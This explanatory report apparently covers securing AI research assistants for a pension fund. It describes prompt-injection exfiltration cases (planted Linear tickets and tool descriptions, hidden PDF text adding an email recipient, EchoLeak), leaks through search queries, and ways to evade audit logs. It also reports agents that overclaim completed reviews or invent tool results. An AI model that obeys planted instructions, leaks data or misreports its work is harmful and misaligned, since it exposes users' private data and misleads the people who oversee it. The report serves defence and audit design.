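Private data can also leak when no attacker has planted anything. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an observer could infer from an assistant's web searches alone. Each of its 1,001 tasks is a chain of questions, in which each answer supplies a name or figure for the next question. Most tasks require the assistant to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. The observer, another language model, sees the searches in order but not the documents or the answers.

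In one example, the assistant searches twice for the growth in a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. It then searches for something else that involves 15%. Each query looks harmless, but an observer who sees all three can infer that the chain's online traffic grew by 15%.

Gurung and colleagues counted a task as leaking if the observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. The first rewarded only progress on the task. The second also penalised searches that revealed private information, alone or combined with earlier ones.

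| Version of the model | Tasks solved in full | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained on the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained on the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained on both, with a prompt about privacy | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained on both, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training on the task alone made the leaks worse, partly because the model made 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8. The privacy-trained model also searched more than the original, at 5.1 queries, but named the company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%. A prompt about privacy was less effective than privacy training. It reduced the original model's leaks only to 25.5%, mainly by making it search less, and its effect on other models varied widely.

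These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks so that private facts would shape the searches, drew the documents from only three invented companies, and gave the observer every query. But a more capable observer may infer more. On a sample of 100 tasks, the main observer found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained model's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. Opus also judged its own guesses, so some of the difference may come from more generous marking.

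The pension fund can't retrain its supplier's model, but its separate web session prevents most of this because the queries can reveal only what the analyst typed and what the web returned.

Connectors receive queries too. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, Rehberger connected ChatGPT's Deep Research to Linear, a task-tracking service, and to a small MCP server he wrote to log whatever it received. At the time, ChatGPT accepted a custom connector only if it offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch", so neither could change or delete anything.

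Rehberger planted instructions in Linear tickets and in his server's tool description, then asked ChatGPT to list open issues. ChatGPT sent his server confidential details from the tickets. One query combined the name of a live service with credentials from separate tickets. Both of the server's tools were read-only, but the queries sent to them still carried private data out.

An old ticket that Rehberger had written to test another company's assistant also unexpectedly prompted ChatGPT to look for a way to post a message on Slack. He advises users not to combine sensitive sources with untrusted connectors in the same research task. At the pension fund, this rules out using a small supplier's connector in the private session, even one that only searches.

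### Making output safe to display and use

Because a stranger may have influenced what the model writes, the orchestrator has to escape the text before passing it to another program. Escaping means changing or packaging the text so that the program handles it as data and never as commands. The method depends on the program:

- For HTML, the orchestrator replaces special characters, such as the angle brackets around tags, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. A report also needs headings and tables, so the orchestrator converts the model's Markdown to HTML and then keeps only approved elements. Both forms of Markdown link become the same HTML element, so a filter at this stage would have caught the form EchoLeak used. The filter has to finish before the browser receives the page.
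- For SQL, the orchestrator puts the model's values into a parameterised query written by a developer. This doesn't help if the model writes the whole query. In that case, the database account should have read-only access to the few tables the task needs.
- For spreadsheets, the orchestrator stores text explicitly as text. Otherwise, a spreadsheet program may treat a cell that begins with an equals, plus, minus or at sign as a formula, and some formulas can send the contents of other cells to a web address. Simply banning these signs would also remove a return of −2%, so the orchestrator should check that such values are numbers and store them as numbers.
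- For shells, which are programs that run typed commands, punctuation in a file name can start a second command. The orchestrator should bypass the shell, start the required program directly and pass it each value separately. It should also reject unexpected values that begin with a hyphen, because many programs interpret them as options.

Escaping prevents the output from running as code, but a correctly escaped report can still contain a link with a fee quote in its address. The report viewer should therefore load nothing from outside servers. If the analyst needs a chart from a website, the web session can save a copy, and the fund's own server can supply it later.

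The fund can adapt OpenAI's exact-address rule for links. The web session keeps a list of the pages it opened, and the viewer makes a link clickable only if its full address is on that list. Those addresses cannot contain private data unless the analyst typed it in. The model could still leak information through its choice of which link to get the analyst to click, but there are at most 60 addresses.

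A content security policy gives the viewer a second line of defence. This is a rule that the server sends with a page and the browser enforces. For the fund's reports, it could be:

`default-src 'none'; img-src 'self'; style-src 'self'; form-action 'none'`

The browser then loads images and styling only from the report's own server, runs no scripts and submits no forms. Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images from arbitrary sites, according to Rehberger. The policy doesn't prevent the analyst from clicking a link. It also no longer applies once someone exports the report to a word processor, so the export function has to remove remote content too. EchoLeak shows that the fund has to check every approved domain for services that fetch other addresses. It can avoid most of that work by approving only its own server.

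Lists of permitted destinations have the same weakness on the assistant's side. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address is not enough. The fund's gateway should recheck the destination after every redirect. If an approved service accepts uploads, the gateway should also add the fund's own credential and reject any other. This would have stopped the upload from Claude Cowork. OpenAI adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which users may approve out of habit.

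The orchestrator can also compare outgoing queries with a list of private terms, such as the names of planned deals. This catches careless leaks, but it would miss ShadowLeak's Base64 string and most of the queries in MosaicLeaks, each of which looks harmless on its own. Removing every name stops more leaks but makes some searches useless. For example, an assistant can't look up an infrastructure fund's published fees without naming the fund.

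When the analyst has to approve a query, as when researching a company named in a confidential memo, the approval screen should also show the session's earlier queries. This lets the analyst judge what the search provider would learn from all of them together.

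## What must an audit trail record?

Filters and approvals sometimes fail, so the fund needs an audit trail, a protected record that lets an investigator reconstruct what the assistant read, decided and did. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, named accountability gaps among the new risks of AI agents when it announced the Five Eyes guidance.

Suppose an infrastructure manager complains that a rival has learned the fee it quoted to the pension fund in confidence. The investigator's questions determine what the log has to contain:

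| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for what? | User, assistant's own identity, session, time, text of the request |
| Which software did the work? | Versions of the model, the standing instructions and the tool |
| What had the assistant read? | Source address of each item, hash of its content, whether an outsider could have written it |
| What did it do? | Tool name, arguments, result |
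| Under whose authority? | Policy decision, and who approved what, and when |
| What left the fund? | Destination, hash of the data sent |
| What else did the same content touch? | The content hash again, searchable across all sessions and stored memory |

The log needs a hash of each page or file as well as its address, because the content can change after the assistant reads it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also records the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran. The two differ when the orchestrator changes or refuses a call, and a refused call may be the first sign of an attack.

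The orchestrator has to fill in the source field itself, because a document can contain false information about where it came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which one planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The saved agent logs in that experiment never included timestamps and rarely included approvals.

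### Three records of one leak

In this invented incident, the analyst asked the assistant to compare the fees that managers A, B and C had quoted and to email the result to a colleague. Manager A's PDF contained hidden text with a further address, X. The private session produced these records, each of which also holds the analyst's name, the assistant's identity, the session number and the versions of the model and its instructions:

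| Field | Record 41 | Record 42 | Record 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:48 | 10:05:20 |
| Tool and version | Open document, 3.2 | Search mailbox, 5.0 | Send email, 5.0 |
| Arguments | Manager A's fee schedule | "fee quote", from A, B or C | Message to two recipients |
| Source | Document store, written by an outsider | Mailbox, written by outsiders | Records 41 and 42 |
| Content hash | 7c1e… | 5a08… | 91d0… |
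| Policy decision | Allowed: permitted folder | Allowed: named correspondents | Approval required |
| Approval | None | None | Analyst, 10:05:14, for message 91d0… and both addresses |
| Result | Six pages | Four messages | Mail server accepted it |
| Destination | None | None | Colleague, address X |

The investigator looks for outgoing messages that drew on manager B's quote and finds record 43. The analyst's request, in record 40, mentions only the colleague, so address X must have come from somewhere else. The investigator searches the stored content and finds X only in the PDF from record 41, in text too pale for the analyst to notice. The approval covers both addresses, so the software worked as designed and the analyst missed the extra recipient.

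The investigator then searches every other session for the hash 7c1e… to see who else's assistant opened the file. A re-saved copy could have a different hash, so the search should also include address X.

These records prove that X was in the PDF before the assistant used it, but not that the PDF caused the email. The inference that it did is strong here because X appears nowhere else. Rerunning the session without the PDF would be a more direct test, but models don't always repeat their behaviour. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran one incident from a simulated bank, twice unchanged and twice with the suspect input removed. The incident didn't recur in any of the runs.

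Longer attacks are harder to piece together. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that made a coding agent register an attacker's access key, read email, verify an account and clear its own memory, in between legitimate steps. Several of these calls shared no data, so an investigator who only followed data from call to call would miss some of them. Once somebody has noticed a suspicious call, AgentTracer works backwards from it, comparing each earlier call with what the user's request permits. It found the call that had brought in the planted text in 94% of cases, in logs that also held 9,000 harmless calls.

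An investigator also needs to know which record each citation in the assistant's report refers to. Yun and colleagues gave two language models the logs of 64 simulated banking cases and asked which record the agent had cited for a value such as an account number. In one version, the logs contained citation labels but no table linking them to records. One of the models, Claude Sonnet, found every record that contained the value. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required the missing table, it also claimed to know which record the agent had cited, without enough evidence to tell. It guessed correctly in 22 of them, so a test that checked only whether answers were right would have hidden the problem. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

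### Why the orchestrator has to write the log

A model's description of its work is generated text and can be wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough for them to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never saw a single line of at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its final answer to have completed the review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers used another model to classify the wording of the answers, but identified the files each agent had seen through a mechanical check of its tool records. An analyst who wants to know whether the assistant read all ten fee schedules should therefore count the document calls in the log.

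An agent can also act on its own false account of what a tool returned. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a payment confirmation that was not in the tool's output, then created calendar entries for the booking.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. AgentTracer needs it to connect calls that share no data. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The fund could keep the reasoning where it is available, mark it as model output, and use it for leads, but proof of what the assistant did has to come from the orchestrator's records.

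Even a log written by ordinary software can have gaps. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without the log recording it. Pistachio says another researcher had reported the flaw a year earlier. It also says Microsoft fixed the flaw in August, rated it "important" and told Pistachio it had no plans to disclose it. Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request after the fix, and the log listed the file (*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025).

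Neither account explains the cause, but the symptom suggests that the log entry depended on the links in Copilot's answer. The software that fetched the file should have created the entry instead. The fund can test for such gaps by asking its assistant to summarise a marker document without naming it, then comparing the assistant's log with the document store's access log.

The orchestrator also has to log events between tool calls, such as saving a note to memory or shortening a long conversation. If manager A's PDF had planted a note in memory and the email had gone out a month later, a log of tool calls alone would show no source for address X. Shah and Kathrotia tested this with 120 runs that contained deliberate faults. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while their own format, which covers these internal events, revealed 98.3%. They chose faults that involve such events,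 so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary incidents. The extra records are small, at about 524 bytes each.

### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who wanted to hide the leak could edit record 43. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. If someone removes address X from record 43, the record's recalculated hash no longer matches the stored h(43). If they replace h(43) too, h(44) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering records in the middle breaks the chain in the same way. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates every hash and reports the first mismatch.

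The chain alone can't reveal that somebody has cut off its end. If an intruder deletes record 43 and everything after it, records 1 to 42 still form a valid chain. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also alter record 43 and recalculate every later hash. The fund therefore needs an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash and record number that nobody with access to the log can change. If the anchor holds h(50), a log that ends at record 42 is incomplete, and a rewritten log produces a different h(50).

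Records written since the last anchor remain exposed, so hourly anchoring leaves up to an hour of records at risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their anchors on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and recommend the blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper.

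A hash chain protects only the records written to it. A chain would still have been valid despite Copilot's missing entries, and an intruder who controls the orchestrator can add false records that pass every check.

### Logs as a source of leaks

A complete log of the fee comparison contains all three managers' quotes, the analyst's email and the hidden instructions, so it is both a private store and a source of untrusted content. If the fund let its original assistant search the log, the number of leak paths would double from 18 to 36 (4 × 3 × 3).

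Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full content outside the chain and encrypt it with a separate key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events needs only three keys. Each record in the chain holds a hash and basic details such as the tool and time. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) deletes the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the records and adds an entry for the deletion. The chain can still be verified because it never included the encrypted content.

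A leftover hash can still reveal a short secret. If the fund hashed a fee quote on its own, anyone with the hash could find the fee by hashing all 1,000 values from 0.00% to 9.99% and looking for the match. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can calculate it without a secret key, and it still lets the investigator find the same PDF in two sessions.

Deciding how long to keep the content is harder. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping a conversation for as long as any memory derived from it exists, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. But Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record of Copilot opening a file could bring that file into a lawsuit, even if Copilot opened it only briefly.

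Investigators may want a language model to search a large log for them, but an attacker can plant text in the log to manipulate that model. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which attackers sent crafted requests to a computer system, and the resulting log data led the AI agents managing the system to compromise it. The model that reads the fund's log should therefore have no outward channel and no tools that change anything. Ordinary software should check that every record the model cites exists and contains the value attributed to it.

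### What customers of hosted assistants can see

The fund can write a full log only if it runs the orchestrator. With a hosted assistant, the supplier writes the log and decides what customers receive, and ShadowLeak's requests, for example, appeared only in OpenAI's own records. Microsoft publishes a list of the common fields in Copilot's audit log, which can be compared with what an investigator needs:

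| Needed | In Microsoft's list |
|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version and publisher of the model |
| Content read | Identifier, address and sensitivity label of each file or message, but no hash |
| Signs of attack | Whether Microsoft detected an injection in an item |
| Web searches | Whether Copilot used Bing, but not the query |
| Request and answer | Message identifiers without the text |
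| Policy decision | Details when a policy blocked or restricted access to an item |
| Approval | Not listed |

The injection flag would not have helped with EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's detector. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, customers can get the text of conversations elsewhere, either from compliance records in the user's mailbox or through a separate programming interface. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the record and keeps the logs for 180 days, so the fund would have to export them before then to be able to investigate anything older.

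Before buying any hosted assistant, the fund should ask for a sample log of one session and try to reconstruct the session from it. If the fund runs its own connector servers, it can also log every request that reaches them.

### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the supplier and the organisation using the system. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An assistant that compares investment fees probably falls outside both annexes, but the same software could become high-risk if the fund used it to screen job applicants.

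Article 12 specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result, and doesn't mention tamper evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. Record 43, for example, shows that the analyst approved the email but not whether they read it.

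Two standards are meant to fill in the details. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical basis for AI logging, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Once the European standard is harmonised, a supplier that follows it can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Neither standard was finished in June 2026, when the international one had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments.

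VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) includes a December 2025 summary of the international draft. The summary mentions timestamps and user identities, but most of its detail is about errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. Those error details would not have recorded the leak in record 43, which produced no error. The draft also sets no log format, so two suppliers could both follow it and produce logs that an investigator can't easily combine.

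Formats for agent logs are less developed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that cover times, component roles and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia point out that these omit whether a source is trusted, where a memory came from and how often the assistant used an approval. An Internet Engineering Task Force draft defines a hash-chained log for agents, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it provides no way to disclose selected events and includes no evaluation. Common Criteria has audit requirements for products in general, and OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 testable requirements for AI systems, with one chapter on monitoring and logging.

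## What can a Common Criteria or FIPS certificate say about such an assistant?

A supplier may answer the pension fund's questions about permissions and logs by producing a security certificate. A Common Criteria certificate covers a whole product or part of one, while a certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US standard, covers the component that performs encryption. The fund needs to find out which security claims were checked, because they may not cover an attack through a poisoned PDF.

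### How an evaluation works

Common Criteria began as a joint project of several governments. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish it in five parts as ISO/IEC 15408. Their new edition, published in spring 2026, mainly changes terminology from the 2022 edition and makes some corrections.

An evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, or part of a product, that the evaluators will examine. The definition includes the version and the settings.
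2. The developer writes a security target, a document listing the threats the product should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the requirements it meets.
3. An independent laboratory checks the security target for gaps and contradictions, and then checks the product against it.
4. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

A security target applies to one product, while a protection profile sets out threats and requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls. Governments or groups of buyers often write protection profiles. A developer can claim that a security target conforms to a protection profile, so buyers can compare products that make the same claim.

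The requirements come in two kinds. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as refusing access to people without permission. Assurance requirements describe what the developer must supply and what the evaluators must do to check the product, such as reading the design or trying to break in.

The introduction to Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods can produce "meaningless evaluation results". It advises buyers to check which properties the evaluators examined, and how. The standard does not cover administrative measures or the decision to put a product into operation. The fund's rules about who may approve an email, and its decision to use the assistant, therefore need a separate assessment.

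### What the levels measure

Developers usually choose their assurance requirements as a package called an evaluation assurance level, or EAL. The Slovenian edition of Part 5 of the ISO/IEC standard, SIST's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), describes what each of the seven levels contains. Part 3 names the five grades of vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them.

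| Level | Name | Vulnerability analysis | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Survey | Independent tests against a specification, and a check of the user guidance |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Standard | A description of the design, and the developer's own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Standard | Checks on security where the developer works |
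| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Focused | Source code |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Methodical | Design descriptions in a structured notation |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Advanced methodical | A mathematical model of the security policy |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Advanced methodical | Design descriptions in mathematical form |

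An assurance level reflects how thoroughly evaluators examined a claim, not how strong the product is. Suppose one supplier has an EAL6 certificate for the claim that its log entries carry the correct time, and another has an EAL2 certificate for the claim that no mailbox text leaves in a web address. The second certificate is more useful to the fund, despite its lower level.

EAL1, the lowest level, also allows a much shorter security target. According to SIST, this level is meant for cases where the threats don't seem serious, and the developer can list the functional requirements without deriving them from threats. A supplier could therefore obtain an EAL1 certificate for an assistant without mentioning prompt injection in the paperwork.

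High EALs are expensive, and foreign authorities may not recognise them. Countries in the international recognition arrangement generally accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a jointly developed protection profile. The US scheme has largely replaced EALs with evaluation against its approved protection profiles, so a missing EAL on an American certificate is no reason for suspicion.

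### A security target for the fund's assistant

Suppose the fund's supplier wants a certificate for the reference monitor in the orchestrator, together with the software that holds access tokens, filters the report and writes the log. The model stays outside the target of evaluation. A first draft of the security problem might be:

- **Assets:** the contents of the mailbox and the document store, the access tokens, the permission table and the log.
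- **Threats:** an outsider's document makes the model request a call that sends private data out, a thief uses a copied token, one employee's session returns another employee's files, or an intruder edits the log.
- **Organisational policy:** a person approves every outgoing email.
- **Assumptions:** the assistant has no network connection that bypasses the monitor, administrators label sources correctly, the mail service enforces scopes, and analysts read what they approve.

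The assumptions deserve the closest reading. Evaluators take them as true when they test the product, so a developer can exclude a difficult problem from the evaluation by assuming it won't arise. In the invented leak to address X, the analyst approved an email with an extra recipient. A certified monitor would also have allowed that email and still met every requirement, because the evaluators would have assumed that the analyst would notice the extra recipient.

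The developer then turns the problem into objectives for the product and for its surroundings, and has to trace each one back to a threat, policy or assumption in the security target. To meet the product's objectives, the developer selects components from the catalogue in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard. A component's name combines a class, a family and a number. For example, FDP_ACC.2 is the second component of the access control policy family (ACC) in the class for protecting user data (FDP).

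| Purpose | Components in the 2026 edition | Use in the fund's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | FDP_ACC.2 Complete access control; FDP_ACF.1 Security attribute-based access control | Check every tool call against the session type, the tool and the permitted folder |
| Information flow | FDP_IFC.2 Complete information flow control; FDP_IFF.1 Simple security attributes | Send data only if no untrusted text has entered the conversation, or if every recipient may already read it |
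| Incoming documents | FDP_ITC.1 Import of user data without security attributes | Ignore any label inside an outsider's file and assign one by its source |
| Audit | FAU_GEN.1 Audit data generation; FAU_GEN.2 User identity association; FAU_STG.2 Protected audit data storage; FPT_STM.1 Reliable time stamps | Record each call with its user and time, and protect the record |
| Identification | FIA_UID.2 User identification before any action; FIA_UAU.2 User authentication before any action; FIA_USB.1 User-subject binding | Tie each session to an analyst who has logged in |
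| Expiry | FMT_SAE.1 Time-limited authorization; FMT_REV.1 Revocation | End access when the task finishes or an administrator withdraws it |
| Cryptography | FCS_CKM.1 Cryptographic key generation; FCS_CKM.6 Timing and event of cryptographic key destruction; FCS_COP.1 Cryptographic operation; FTP_ITC.1 Inter-TSF trusted channel | Encrypt tokens and logs, and protect connections to the mail service |

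Requirement numbers in older security targets can be misread because the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria changed some of them. In the previous version, FAU_STG.1 required protected storage for the log. It now concerns where the product stores the log, and protected storage is FAU_STG.2. Key destruction has moved from FCS_CKM.4 to FCS_CKM.6.

Most components are templates that the developer completes. FDP_ACF.1, for example, requires the product to enforce access rules, but the developer writes those rules. If they let the report viewer load images only from approved domains, evaluators can confirm that it refuses all others. EchoLeak got past a rule of this kind through a service on an approved domain. Good evaluators might find such a service during vulnerability analysis, but only if loading images through it would violate a claim in the security target. The fund should therefore read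 the completed rules as well as the component names.

The catalogue also covers leaks through an assistant's choices, which it calls illicit information flows. FDP_IFF.5 allows none, and FDP_IFF.3 lets the developer state a maximum capacity for them. FDP_IFF.3 is more realistic for the fund, whose report viewer offers at most 60 clickable addresses. If an attacker owned all 60 pages, one click could distinguish at most 60 values. Two clicks in a known order could distinguish 60 × 60 = 3,600, which is more than enough to identify a fee quote. A security target that states these limits is more informative than one that claims the monitor prevents all leaks.

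### With the model outside the boundary

Leaving the model outside makes the evaluation manageable because evaluators don't need to predict what a language model will write. They can replace the model with a test program that writes the worst tool calls they can think of, and the monitor should return the same result each time. The fund's permission table has seven tools and two kinds of session, so 14 combinations. Testing each with a trusted and an untrusted conversation, and with recipients who may and may not read the data, gives at most 56 basic cases. Evaluators also have to try awkward inputs, such as redirected addresses and oddly encoded text.

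A developer could aim for EAL4 with such a monitor if it is small enough, because evaluators can read its ordinary source code and compare it with a definite policy. The certificate could then support the fund's claim that no private text leaves in a web or image address.

The certificate would not cover the assistant's answers. The monitor would still have worked correctly if a promoter's pages caused the model to rank an expensive fund first, or if a manager's hidden text caused it to report the wrong fee to a colleague who was entitled to receive the note. A supplier that advertised "a Common Criteria certified AI assistant" based on this evaluation would be inviting customers to trust answers that the evaluators never examined.

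The boundary can also be too small. If the report viewer is outside it and loads images directly, private data can leave without passing through the monitor. The security target then has to include the assumption that someone else has secured the viewer. Comparing a diagram of the target of evaluation with the fund's own data-flow diagram would show which of the 18 leak paths the certificate covers.

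### With the model inside the boundary

A certificate would cover injection itself only if the developer put the model inside the target of evaluation and claimed, for example, that it never follows instructions in a retrieved document. The Part 2 catalogue contains no such requirement. Developers may write their own requirements, called extended components, but evaluators must be able to decide objectively whether the product meets them. That is hard here because people can disagree about whether a sentence in a PDF, such as "Payment must reach this account by Friday", is an instruction or information.

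The evidence is also a problem, because from EAL2 the developer has to describe how the product's parts produce its security behaviour. A developer can describe a language model's architecture and hand over its weights, but nobody can point to the part of the weights that makes the model ignore a stranger's order. The developer can't leave this evidence out and claim the rest of the level, because the rules for assurance levels in SIST allow developers to add requirements to an EAL but not to remove a component.

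Tests of a model are also less repeatable. The same input can produce different outputs, and a small change of wording can turn a failed attack into a successful one. A developer could make the claim measurable by promising that at most 1% of a fixed set of attacks will succeed. Evaluators could check that, but the certificate would cover only those attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that attackers who adapt can defeat defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks.

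Then there is the penetration test. Evaluators rate the effort an attack needs by adding points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. In the 2022 version of the evaluation methodology, a total below 10 counts as an attack that even someone with basic abilities can carry out, and a product that falls to one fails every grade of vulnerability analysis. Consider a fund manager who spends up to a week on the hidden text in a PDF:

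1 (up to a week) + 3 (proficient attacker) + 0 (public knowledge) + 1 (easy access) + 0 (standard equipment) = 5

The scores for expertise and access depend on judgement. Raising either by one step gives a total of 8, which still fails at every level. Raising both gives 1 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 11, which is enough for the two lowest grades of vulnerability analysis, and so for EAL1 to EAL3, but not for EAL4. Depending on how the evaluators scored the attack, a model that sometimes obeys such text could therefore fail even at EAL1 if its security target claimed complete resistance to injection. This is arguably a strength of Common Criteria, since the method can expose a claim that no current model can support, but suppliers may respond by leaving the claim out.

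### Protection profiles for AI

Some specialists want to evaluate AI systems as a whole anyway. The programme of the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome listed a talk for 1 October 2026, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), about a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems. "Agnostic" means the profile isn't tied to one kind of AI.

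According to the abstract, current practice focuses on trying to exploit the model directly. The presenters propose ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets, which they take from the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282. They argue that this can be a solid basis for certifying an AI system.

For the fund's assistant, such assets might include the model's weights, its standing instructions, its memory and the index of private documents. Penetration testers know how to check whether an intruder can replace the weights or read another department's passages from the index. These tests would be useful, and laboratories could run them without waiting for a theory of how language models work.

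The approach is less convincing for attacks that need no break-in. A promoter who publishes a misleading buying guide needn't access any protected asset, and a manager who shares a PDF has permission to do so. Testers can include such documents in their attacks, but they are still trying wordings on a model and can't tell how many effective ones they have missed. The abstract doesn't explain how the profile would set a pass mark for these cases, and it names no product certified under the profile.

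The modular structure of Common Criteria, in which a module can add requirements to a base protection profile, could help with the question of boundaries. A module for assistants with tools might add requirements for the monitor, approval screens and audit trail to a general AI profile. Part 1 also provides for multi-assurance evaluation, in which parts of one product have different assurance requirements, so a developer could have the monitor examined in depth and the model tested more lightly. This would be more informative than a single low level for the whole product, provided the certificate and the advertising made clear which level applied to each part. The model's behaviour would still lack a specification.

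### Certified products that contain AI

A product that contains an AI assistant can hold a Common Criteria certificate that has almost nothing to do with the assistant. Apple, for example, has had successive versions of iOS evaluated against the US protection profile for mobile devices. That profile covers matters such as encrypting stored data, locking the screen and checking that updates are genuine, so the certificates are good evidence of how well a lost phone protects its data. The profile does not require Siri's answers to be true or the phone's AI features to resist hidden instructions.

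A supplier of research assistants might similarly hold certificates for its operating system, its firewall or the hardware that stores its keys. The fund can find the security target for most certified products on the Common Criteria portal, a public website, and compare it with the assistant on offer. These details matter most:

- the exact product name, version and settings, and whether the supplier is selling the same ones
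- whether the tool calls, the report viewer and the connectors fall inside the boundary
- whether the threats include outsiders who write documents for the assistant to read
- which duties the assumptions leave to the fund
- the rules that the developer wrote into the access control and information flow requirements

If the model appears only as an external system, the certificate can't support a claim about its behaviour.

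### When the product changes

A certificate applies to the version the evaluators examined. This suits a smart card that stays the same for years. An assistant changes whenever its supplier switches models, rewrites the standing instructions or adds a tool. Well over a third of the connectors PromptArmor tracked changed within six weeks. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 between late 2025 and July 2026, and an evaluation can easily take longer than that. If the model is inside the evaluation boundary, the supplier might receive a certificate for a version it has already withdrawn.

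Common Criteria schemes have a procedure for updates, called assurance continuity. The developer analyses the effect of a change and sends the analysis to the certification body. If the effect on security is minor, the certification body extends the certificate to the new version. If it is major, evaluators have to examine the product again, though they can reuse earlier results that still apply. The position of the boundary largely determines how often this happens:

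| Change | Model outside the boundary | Model inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier switches to a new model | The certified product stays the same | Probably a major change |
| The supplier rewrites the standing instructions | The certified product stays the same | An effect that is hard to predict without new tests |
| A connector adds a tool | No effect if the monitor refuses unknown tools | New tests, because the tool's description reaches the model |
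| An administrator permits a new web domain | Depends on whether the evaluated settings allow it | Depends on the settings, and new pages reach the model |
| The supplier fixes a fault in the monitor | Analysis of the change, then an extension or re-evaluation | The same |

A new model can make the assistant less safe while the monitor's certificate remains valid. For example, the model might write more persuasive requests for approval. The fund needs to run its own tests after each model change, whatever the certificate covers.

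None of the seven levels requires the developer to have a procedure to fix flaws found after certification. The standard covers this in a separate family of requirements, ALC_FLR, which SIST describes as a common addition. An entry such as "EAL4 augmented with ALC_FLR.2" means that evaluators checked such a procedure. For a monitor that faces new ways of encoding stolen data every few months, that addition may be more useful to the fund than the next level up.

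Most assistants also depend on several suppliers. Part 3 has a class of requirements for products built from components that evaluators have already examined, and these cover what one component relies on another to do. If the monitor and the document connector both have certificates, evaluators can test whether data keeps the monitor's labels when it passes between them. They can't use this method to extend the certificates to an unevaluated mail service, whose correct behaviour remains an assumption.

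### The European scheme and hosted assistants

The EU has its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria, called EUCC. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024 through Implementing Regulation 2024/482, and it has applied since 27 February 2025. It is voluntary unless another law or a buyer requires it.

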